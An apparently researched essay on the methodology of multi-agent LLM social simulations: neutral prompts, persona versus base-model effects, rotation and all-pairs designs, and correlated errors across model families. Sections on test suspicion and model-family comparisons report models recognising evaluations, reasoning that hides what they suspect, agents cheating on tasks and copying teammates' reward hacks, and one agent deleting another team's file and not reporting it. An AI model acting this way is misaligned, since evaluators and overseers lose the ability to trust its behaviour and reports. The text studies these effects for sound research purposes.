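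The herd experiment by Cho and colleagues (2025) told an agent how many others had chosen each answer and recorded whether it changed its own. In the new version, the agent had to learn the others' views by talking to them. An odds ratio of 1.54 is moderate. If 20 per cent of agents changed their answers after a discussion, for example, about 28 per cent would after seeing the counts. The agents may have followed the counts because they recognised a conformity experiment, as the researchers suggest. But a count is also clearer evidence than a conversation, and Itkin found that GPT-4o followed a majority more strongly when the prompt stated the number of votes.

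The original pattern survived in the fifth case. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had added agents to a network one at a time and let each newcomer choose its friends. A few agents became very popular, and the number of friends roughly followed a power law:

P(k) ∝ k^(−α)

where P(k) is the probability that an agent has k friends. With an exponent α of about 2, an agent is four times less likely to have 20 friends than 10. The original prompt listed everyone's number of friends, which hints at the theory of preferential attachment, in which popular members attract still more friends. In the new version, each newcomer talked to every member and chose on the basis of its impressions. The exponent rose from 1.90 to 2.13, a difference well within the margin of error.

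The same pattern may have a different cause when newcomers can't see who is popular. They may all be drawn to the same agreeable personalities because of a shared disposition rather than preferential attachment. The evidence for the pattern is also limited, since five networks of 300 agents are too small to rule out many similar curves.

The reproductions show that instructions and stated facts can produce much of a reported effect. They provide weaker evidence about whether agents remember an experiment, because only the social-balance experiment separately tested the effect of disguising the experiment. They also used old models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini.

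### Agents that suspect a test

Recognising a known experiment is different from suspecting a test. An agent may recognise the ultimatum game but take the prompt for a student's homework, or it may suspect that a quarrel over a server is a test even though it resembles no published experiment. Suspicion of being tested is now common in the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases.

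That figure depends on what the model reveals, and the institute found that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. Recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An agent may therefore suspect it is being tested without ever mentioning it.

Choosing a different model family is unlikely to keep agents from recognizing tests for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

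Suspicion matters to an experiment only if it changes what agents do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested this at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six of their models behaved safely less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when watched. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

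Hsu and Arnesen then told agents that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling agents the evaluation's correct purpose changed their success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. In a bargaining experiment, whether agents think the test measures honesty or profit may therefore matter more than whether they suspect they are being tested.

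The null result could have occurred even if suspicion strongly affects behaviour, because most of the agents may already have suspected an evaluation, and telling them they were in one would then have given them little new information. A fuller test would also need agents that are confident they are in real use, which is hard to arrange without deceiving them.

The effect can also differ between versions of one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice tested two Claude models on a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Half the prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent in Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.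 The line also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's purpose matters more than the mere fact that it is a test.

If one agent writes that the town is probably a simulation, its neighbours may come to share this suspicion and start to treat theft as harmless. This would be a real interaction effect, but it might never occur in deployment. Researchers can test for it by blocking such messages in half of the runs.

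### Remedies and their limits

A neutral prompt contains only what the agents need to take part. The PIMMUR researchers suggest testing each sentence of the prompt. A sentence steers the agents if the simulation would still run without it but the result would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, "talk to your neighbours" passes and "be sceptical" fails. The outcome depends on the research question, so a selfish persona steers the agents in a study of whether they share, but is part of the design in a study of how selfish agents treat one another. No wording is completely neutral. Whether the prompt calls the other player a partner, an opponent or Player 2, the name suggests something to the agent.

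To test how much an instruction affects agents' behaviour, a researcher can run the experiment with the original instruction, without it, and with its opposite. In the fake-news experiment, agents with no instruction behaved more like those told to distrust what fitted their beliefs than like those told to show confirmation bias. The original instruction, to show confirmation bias, had therefore moved agents far from their default. A large difference between the two instructed versions shows only that the model follows instructions, so the researcher also has to compare them with the version without an instruction.

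Researchers can test whether an agent is repeating a remembered answer by changing the payoffs so that the answer is wrong. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, a selfish player gives nothing. If the program multiplies the pot by five instead of two, each coin returns 1.25 coins to its giver, so even a selfish player should give everything. An agent that still keeps its coins may be repeating the textbook answer, or it may have miscalculated, so the researcher should first ask a separate copy of the agent to calculate the return on one coin.

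How well a disguised setting works depends on the model used as the agent. The PIMMUR researchers used GPT-4o to check their redesigned prompts and discarded any whose underlying theory it could identify. That may have been enough for agents running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, but the audit suggests that newer models recognise more, so the check should use a model at least as capable as the agents. Experiments also need more than one disguise, because models are sensitive even to the format of a prompt and a new story can change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognition.

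A more thorough remedy is to use a model whose training data can't include the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* mentions several models trained only on historical text, including Talkie-13B, which its developers describe as a language model "from 1930". The naming game came decades later, so such a model could not recall it. If its agents also settled on a shared letter, that would show that agents can reach this result without recalling the experiment. But these models are small, so their agents might fail to agree because they had not understood the rules.

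The simplest check is to ask the model what it thinks the study is about. The researcher should ask a separate copy, because asking an agent during play may create the suspicion the researcher is trying to detect. The question should also be open, since "What is happening here?" reveals less about the study than a request to name a theory. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the study, and a wrong one is mildly reassuring, but neither shows what influences the agents' behaviour.

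*The PIMMUR Principles* cites a finding from hypnosis research that suggests a better use of the answers. Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Researchers can likewise compare agents that identify the study with agents that don't, though the two kinds of agent may also differ in capability. They can avoid this problem by assigning statements of the study's purpose at random. Half of the groups get an extra sentence stating the true purpose, and some of the others get a sentence stating a false one, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. If the true and false purposes lead to the same behaviour, the agents' beliefs about the study are probably not causing the result.

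## Varying the models in a group

If every agent runs on the same base model, the result may hold only for that model, even if the researcher varies the prompt, the payoffs and the story. Varying the model shows how widely the result holds. It is also the most direct way to find out whether agents in a group agree because they are copies of the same model.

### Uniform, mixed and all-pairs designs

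A researcher who reports testing several models may have done any of the things in this table, and each answers a different question.

| Design | Groups to run with models A, B and C | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated uniform groups | One group of A, one of B, one of C | Does the result hold for other models? |
| Mixed group | One group containing A, B and C | What happens when different models meet? |
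| All pairs | AA, BB, CC, AB, AC and BC | Does behaviour depend on the agent's own model, its partner's model or the particular match? |

Flint Ashery and colleagues, for example, repeated their naming game with different models, using only one model in each group. Groups reached agreement whichever model they used, but the size of the minority needed to overturn that agreement varied by model. Neither result predicts what a mixed group would do. If agents on one model always settle on M and agents on another always settle on Q, a group containing both might settle on either letter or never agree.

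Running a single mixture of models shows how the group behaves but rarely why. In Emergence AI's mixed town, for instance, any of the four models could have caused a change in the others.

An all-pairs design makes it possible to assign the cause, because every model meets every other model and also itself. The way an agent on model i treats an agent on model j then has four parts:

y(i, j) = average + actor(i) + partner(j) + match(i, j)

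Suppose agents give their partners 10 coins on average. Agents on model i give everyone 3 more than average, and agents on model j receive 2 more than average from everyone. An agent on i should then give an agent on j 15 coins. If it gives 19, the extra 4 are specific to this pairing of models. Measuring this effect for every pair takes several runs per pair, and there are 15 pairs for five models and 55 for ten, counting pairs of the same model.

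### Why a persona is no substitute for another model

Giving each copy of one base model a different persona is easier than using different models, but a persona only adds instructions. The copies still have the same knowledge and habits. If the model has learned a false fact, an engineer, a poet and a nurse played by that model will probably all repeat it. When the personas do behave differently, the copies may just be following their instructions to act differently.

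Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, compared in passing the effects of varying agents' personas and changing their base model. They gave agents personas that differed in gender, age, ethnicity and occupation, and matched each team with one that had no personas, using four small open models and four question-answering tasks. Personas lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points in flat teams, where agents discuss and vote, and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. Changing the base model had a far larger effect. On common-sense questions, flat teams scored 66 per cent with DeepSeek and 85 per cent with Qwen.

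The small persona effects call for some caution, because Muralidharan and colleagues mark a t-statistic of −0.25 as significant, which it can't be. There is also no obvious reason for a persona's occupation to help with general knowledge. But personas can matter a great deal in social settings, as Anchor's crimes in the rebuilt town showed.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent's base model can still be identified from its writing when it is given a persona. Agents built on five base models wrote 145,090 posts and comments in simulated social networks. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences identified the base model behind a text 92 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time for personas it had never seen. It picked the right persona out of 43 only 33 per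 cent of the time, though that is 14 times better than chance.

That comparison favours the model, because choosing among five models is easier than choosing among 43 personas, and a single comment may reveal little about its author's interests. When Roytburg and Ippolito gave a classifier all of an agent's posts at once, it identified the model in 80 per cent of cases and the persona in 73 per cent. With a method that represents the meaning of the text, the persona was identified slightly more often than the model, in 83 per cent of cases compared with 79 per cent. Personas seem to determine much of what the agents write about, while their writing style seems to depend largely on the base model.

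Researchers can also use a mixed group to check a result first obtained with personas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies how groups lose variety when they generate research ideas. Its original experiments gave personas to copies of one model, so the loss of variety might only have meant that the model couldn't keep its personas distinct. To test this, the researchers put a different base model in each position and generated another 1,375 proposals. But each position had one assigned model, so a difference between a senior agent and its juniors could come from their ranks or their models.

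### How rotation separates the two effects

A rotation design removes that ambiguity by having each model play each persona in turn. Take two models, X and Y, and two blocks of ten personas, A and B. In one run X plays block A and Y plays block B, and in the next they swap. Let m be X's advantage over Y in comments per post, and p the advantage of block A over block B:

- gap between X and Y in the original run = m + p
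- gap between X and Y after the swap = m − p

If the gaps are 5 and 1, the model's advantage is 3 comments per post and the personas' advantage is 2. A researcher with only the original run would have attributed all 5 comments to the model.

The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. If X were especially good at playing the personas in block A, agents in the original run would receive more comments overall, which would look like an ordinary difference between two runs. Repeating the swap with other sets of personas helps to distinguish these two explanations.

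Rotating models through positions is useful even without personas, because a harness often treats the positions differently. Speaking order, or which agent sees which facts, can favour one model for reasons unrelated to the mixture. In the reasoning groups of *Consilience* (2026), moving the same four models to different positions materially changed performance.

### 214 simulated social networks

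Roytburg and Ippolito used rotation to test whether the attention an agent receives depends more on its base model or on its persona. Each persona came from a real Moltbook account and had a name, a biography and up to five old posts. The base models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B, all open models of similar size from different developers. The prompts never named the base model.

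Each model in a network ran ten agents. The 100 two-model networks covered all ten pairs of models, with five random draws of personas per pair and both assignments of models to personas for each draw. The 90 three-model networks covered all ten trios, with three draws per trio and three of the six possible assignments for each draw. Another 24 networks used the same four models, excluding Gemma, with two draws and 12 of the 24 possible assignments for each draw. The whole set took about 3,500 GPU hours.

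Each agent published one post before the run started. A run lasted 100 steps, and about 30 per cent of the agents took a turn at each step. On its turn, an agent saw a summary of its own recent activity and a feed of posts, and could write one post or comment. The feed favoured recent posts and posts with many comments, with some randomness for each agent, but hid comment counts. If one model's agents had written too large a share of the posts, the program temporarily stopped them from posting.

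To measure attention, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the comments that agents on model X left for agents on model Y with the number expected if everyone commented at random. They call the difference excess engagement:

H(X→Y) = observed share of all comments / expected share − 1

For two different models, the expected share is

(n_X / n) × (n_Y / (n − 1))

where n_X and n_Y are the numbers of agents on each model and n is the total. With two groups of ten, this is 10/20 × 10/19 = 0.263. The 19 is there because agents' comments on their own posts don't count. Within a group, each agent has only nine others to comment on, so the expected share is 10/20 × 9/19 = 0.237. The two directions between groups and the two within them add up to 1.

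In the two-model networks, H from Magistral to gpt-oss averaged +0.42, so Magistral agents' comments on gpt-oss posts made up about 37 per cent of all comments instead of 26 per cent.

H also rises when a model's agents write a large share of the comments. If X's agents wrote 60 per cent of all comments and chose their targets at random, H would be +0.20 towards both groups. A single positive value is therefore not evidence of a preference, and a researcher should compare how X's agents treat different targets. Dividing by the number of comments X's agents wrote would remove the problem.

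### Which models attracted comments

In the 94 two- and three-model networks that included gpt-oss, agents running it received an average of 1.42 times their fair share of comments. They received more than their fair share in 97 per cent of these networks and were the most popular in 94 per cent. Magistral agents tended to receive less than their fair share. With the rest of the assignment unchanged, the same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss and 8.9 when run on Magistral.

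The all-pairs results suggest that gpt-oss was popular in general. In the two-model networks, Magistral's average H towards all five models was +0.09, and the average H of all five towards gpt-oss was +0.28. The overall average was −0.02. Adding Magistral's actor effect and gpt-oss's partner effect to the overall average predicts an H of +0.39 for Magistral towards gpt-oss. The observed value was +0.42, only 0.03 higher, so almost none of it is attributable to a special affinity between the two.

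Magistral's unpopularity depended more on which other models were in the network. Gemma came last in 30 of 39 further four-model networks that included it. Results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the two- and three-model networks, Gemma's individual posts drew more comments than average, but its agents received fewer comments in total, presumably because they posted less.

Agents couldn't see which model had written a text, so they responded to the text itself. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the length and style of posts, adding the base model and the persona barely improved the predictions. Adjusting for length alone cut gpt-oss's advantage roughly in half. New runs with every post cut to the same length would show whether length is a cause.

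The harness also had a large effect. When Roytburg and Ippolito switched off the limit on posting, GLM-4 agents flooded the feed, and the excess attention to gpt-oss in a three-model network fell from +0.27 to −0.52. When every agent saw the same feed with no randomness, Qwen's preference for gpt-oss disappeared. Roytburg and Ippolito reasonably conclude that posting volume and feed ranking didn't create the effect. But a real platform may have neither a limit on posting nor a randomised feed, so the runs that had both are weak evidence that gpt-oss would be popular there.

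### Does the effect grow with the number of models?

Roytburg and Ippolito also conclude that the base model matters more as the number of models grows. They base this on the share of the variance between agents in comments per post that a regression can explain.

| | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per network | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Different sets of models | 10 | 10 | 1 |
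| Explained by the agent's base model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Explained by persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Explained by the agent's model and its partners' models | 27.8% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Explained by whether the model is gpt-oss | 0.8% | 9.3% | 28.8% |

The sets of models changed along with their number, so the number alone may not explain the rise from 10.2 to 31.7 per cent. A Qwen agent may do well against Magistral and badly against gpt-oss. The two-model data mix both situations, so knowing only that an agent runs on Qwen is of limited use in predicting how well it does. In the four-model data the partners were always the same, so the agent's own model also captures their effect. When the regression includes the partners' models, the explained share hardly changes with the number of models. A stricter analysis, which compared agents only with others in their own network and tested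 its predictions on unseen data, still found a rise from 7 to 15 to 32 per cent, but it also left out the partners' models.

Even a constant preference for gpt-oss would produce a larger excess in a network with more models. Suppose gpt-oss agents attract w times as many comments as agents on any other model. With k equally large groups, their share of all comments is

w / (w + k − 1)

In two-model networks, gpt-oss agents received 65 per cent of comments, or 1.3 times their fair share. That is 1.86 times as many comments as the other model's agents received, a ratio called w. If w stayed the same against each other model, gpt-oss agents would receive 48 per cent of comments in three-model networks, or 1.44 times their fair share. They actually received 50 per cent, or 1.5 times their fair share, so a constant w explains most of the increase relative to fair share. With four models, the same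 w predicts about 1.53 times their fair share, well below the 1.93 times that Roytburg and Ippolito measured.

That larger jump could come from the size of the network. About six agents acted at each step in the two-model networks and about 12 in the four-model ones. In a separate check that kept the number of models at three, Roytburg and Ippolito raised the proportion of agents acting at each step from 30 to 100 per cent, and the excess attention to gpt-oss rose from +0.27 to +0.64. The jump is at least not limited to one set of models, because gpt-oss's excess was between +0.68 and +0.93 in all four sets of four models that included it.

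In networks that mix only a few models, whether base model or persona explains more also depends on which models are included. On unseen data from two-model networks, each explained about 7 per cent. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out every two-model network containing GLM-4, persona explained 13.3 per cent and the agent's own base model only 2.3 per cent. In the four-model networks, base model explained 31.7 per cent, clearly more than persona, but nearly all of that reflects the difference between gpt-oss and the other models.

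A cleaner test would use the same four models throughout and compare networks of all four with networks of each of the six possible pairs. Going from four models to two changes either the total number of agents or the number per model, so each pair would need to be tested at two sizes. Pairs with 20 agents per model match the four-model network's total of 40, and pairs with ten per model match its number of agents per model. If the four-model network differs from both in the same direction, the number of models is the more likely cause.

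### Dose: how many agents of each model

The number of agents running each model can change a result as much as the choice of model. A researcher who compares ten Claude agents with a group of five Claude and five Gemini agents has measured only the effect of five Gemini agents, and the effect of other numbers may not be proportional. For example, a study of the naming game with only even splits would not have shown how much the tipping point differed between models.

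A better plan is to keep the group at ten agents and run it with zero, one, three, five, seven and ten Gemini agents, rotating the personas each time. If thefts rise in proportion to the number of Gemini agents, each may be stealing at its usual rate regardless of the others. If thefts jump between the runs with one and three Gemini agents, or if the Claude agents start to steal, the agents are probably influencing one another. The researcher should count each model's thefts separately, because the group total can rise without any Claude agent changing its behaviour.

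El Kandoussi found that agents in mixed groups differed more from one another in their roles than agents in uniform groups. Different models behave differently even before they interact, so a mixed group might look more varied even if no agent adapted to the others. As a baseline, the researcher can take one agent's messages from each of several uniform groups and score them as if they had come from one group. Only variety beyond that level would suggest that the agents adapted to each other.

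### Capability against diversity

Replacing some agents with a different model usually changes the group's average ability as well as its variety. In *Consilience*, the best uniform group, on Qwen3-32B, solved 98.3 per cent of tasks. Two mixed groups containing several small models solved only 58.6 per cent under the same method of control. We can infer little about diversity from this gap, because small models are weaker on their own. Other mixed groups solved 96.6 per cent under a different method of control, close to the best uniform groups.

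The comparison can also overstate the benefit of mixing models. If a mixed group beats a uniform group of its weakest member, the stronger members may account for the whole gain. The researcher should run a uniform group of each model in the mixture and compare the mixed group with the best of them. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) made this comparison on a formal logic test, with the same number of agents in each group. The mixed group won even when the agents in the best uniform group had varied prompts, which is good evidence that varying the models added something that varying the prompts did not.

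More varied behaviour doesn't always help a group, though. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), agents running the same model often made similar or identical guesses in a coordination game. Mixing models made the guesses more varied but didn't improve the groups' results. The researchers suggest that agents have to adapt to their differences and develop complementary strategies, which neither the same-model nor the mixed groups did.

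### Unequal practice at the task

Models of similar general ability may have had different amounts of practice at the kind of task in the experiment. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task". It differs from having seen the test questions, because a model may have practised on thousands of exams in the same format without seeing the one used in the test.

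Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the computing used in training, c the point at which models start to beat chance, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

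The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same practice data, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematical examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests.

Older models might have caught up because they had more room to improve, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap on purpose. They trained copies of the older models on practice data but not the originals. The copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave both sets the same further training, and the difference fell to 0.6 points. They also found that newer models had no significant advantage on two other tests in their usual format, but did have one when the questions were rewritten as multiple choice.

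In a group experiment, one model could look like a natural leader only because it has had more training in tool use. An agent with this training will finish its work sooner and have more time to direct the others. If the models have open weights, the researcher can fine-tune them all on the same examples of tool use before the experiment.

The correction is less suitable when the outcome is social behaviour, because fine-tuning every model on transcripts of people sharing coins would teach the sharing that the researcher wants to measure. Training the models on the rules, the interface and the arithmetic, without examples of how to treat a partner, is safer. If the developer of a closed model does not allow fine-tuning, the best available substitute is to give every agent the same practice rounds and test whether it can make legal moves and calculate its payoffs.

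### Changing the group and keeping the questions

Researchers can compare group compositions more precisely if every group gets the same tasks. Suppose two groups answer 200 questions each and score 70 and 72 per cent. If each group had its own random questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If both answered the same questions and disagreed on only 12 of them, with the higher-scoring group right on eight and the other on four, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

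*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) reused the same items and, where possible, the same first answers across different kinds of group. The agents ran on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi models. The table shows the change in a group's accuracy, in percentage points, from its first answers to its final ones.

| Group | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
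| Different models, no other change | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Most influence for the most competent agents | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Most influence for the least competent agents | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and ALFWorld is a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks. Mixing models made little difference by itself, but changing which agents had influence shifted the results by several points on three of the four tasks. A researcher who mixes models without controlling influence may therefore attribute an effect to the mixture when it depends on whether the most capable model held the most influential position.

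First answers can't all be reused when the models in a group vary, because a newly added model has to produce its own. Measuring the change from first to final answers partly corrects for the resulting difference in first answers by subtracting each group's starting accuracy. Das and Roy report a change of exactly 0.0 on all four tasks for their uniform group. Either they used that group as the baseline, or its agents never changed the group's answer, in which case the discussion gave the agents nothing to correct.

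*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared uniform and mixed teams of 30 agents on the same 200 items per task. The mixed teams combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Mixing families made the agents' answers less alike, but they were still far from independent. The average correlation between agents' answers fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on hard MMLU questions, from 0.54 to 0.43 on hard mathematics and from 0.86 to 0.78 on GPQA.

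### Versions from one developer

A developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, cheated in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neon's rate was much closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, than to that of 3.8 Flash.

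The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Neon and 3.8 Flash differ in generation and probably in size, so we can't tell from the figures why one cheats more.

In an experiment with groups, "a Gemini agent" is too vague a description. Researchers should give the exact version and settings, and a study that makes claims about model families should include at least two versions from each developer. Otherwise, a difference between Gemini and GPT might come from comparing a light model with a flagship.

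Gray Swan's figures are for agents working alone, and such rates can change greatly when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did so when the cheat they saw had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Replacing one Neon agent with a 3.8 Flash agent might therefore change how the whole team behaves, and experimenters can test this by running the team with each agent in that position.

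## How independent different model families are

Researchers who find the same behaviour in several model families often conclude that it is general. They are assuming that the same thing happened in each family, that the families are separate pieces of evidence, that they tested enough families, and that those families resemble the models the conclusion covers.

A result may not recur across models, whether or not the models are independent. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, agreement recurred on all four base models, but the tipping point did not. Three of the four models were versions of Llama, so the study covered only two families.

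Independence between model families matters more for conclusions that extend beyond the models tested. Someone who only wants to know whether today's five leading families fix prices can test all five, and why they are alike doesn't matter. A researcher who concludes that next year's models will do the same, or that any capable agent would in that situation, is using the five as a sample. If all five learned the behaviour from the same web pages, those pages may be the cause rather than the situation.

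Causal results within one model family still hold even if model families are not independent of each other. For example, if blocking messages lowers prices among Gemini agents, then messages raised prices among those agents, however much Gemini resembles GPT.

### Why models from different developers are alike

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests three reasons why models from different companies might make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public web text, refine them with similar human feedback, and use similar architectures. Spiro's data could not separate these causes.

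Some models also share ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri point out in *PhyloLM* (2024) that most new models inherit training data or initial weights from existing ones. You can't always tell this from the models' names. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

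Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can link families that have no common ancestor. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the most detailed public accusation of distillation in a joint advisory published in September. They allege that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

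The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which can't be right because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The general accusation has other support. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

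Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, defended distillation as common and neutral, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson who had not read the reports attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

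An experimenter needs to know whether the copying made the models alike, not whether it was lawful. Copying also happens between American companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). The Grok and GPT agents in Emergence AI's towns may therefore be related, though it isn't public which Grok models this affected. How much social behaviour passes between models through distillation is unknown. Many of the skills in the advisory are technical, such as coding and mathematics, but it also mentions creative writing and customer service dialogue.

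### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in 1889, when Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across hundreds of societies because some of them might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. If ten related societies have the same custom, it may have arisen only once.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much shared ancestry can matter when comparing languages. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have a larger number of distinct speech sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. Jäger then used a family tree of the languages, built from word lists, to test whether the two features change together as languages evolve. The correlation between these changes was −0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.02). A correlation of about 0.58 remained between whole families, which Jäger attributes to geography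 and historical events.

Another pattern remained after allowing for ancestry, though the correlation was weaker. Languages that use prefixes also tend to use prepositions, which come before the noun, rather than similar words that come after it. The correlation was 0.79 when Jäger treated 422 languages as independent, and 0.35 for changes within the tree, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62.

Linguists have far more families to compare than AI researchers do. A family tree doesn't show borrowing between neighbouring languages, and Jäger's analysis leaves borrowing out. Distillation is closer to borrowing than to descent, so a family tree of language models wouldn't show it either.

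### Models that are wrong together

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so most research on their independence looks at errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often models made the same error on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On the other, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

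Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong answers attract 70, 20 and 10 per cent of those who err, two people answering independently will agree 54 per cent of the time when both are wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Part of the 60 per cent agreement may therefore come from the questions.

Comparing pairs of models is more informative, since every pair answered the same questions. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues conclude that models may be converging as they improve. But accurate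 models miss fewer easy questions, so more of their shared errors may come from trick questions and mistakes in the answer key.

Spiro compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

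The 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses and give unrelated probabilities, scattered around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 27 points. The variance of the coin is 0.25, so their errors correlate at

r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.27²) = 0.77

even though the forecasters have nothing in common. Forecasts by individual people on the same 568 questions would be a better baseline than figures from other research. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of a common tendency, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

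Two models can also share many mistakes just because both make a lot of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated this from correlation. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

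p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is what independent models would produce, and the rest comes from erring on the same claims.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent within a family. With another type of classifier, that rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

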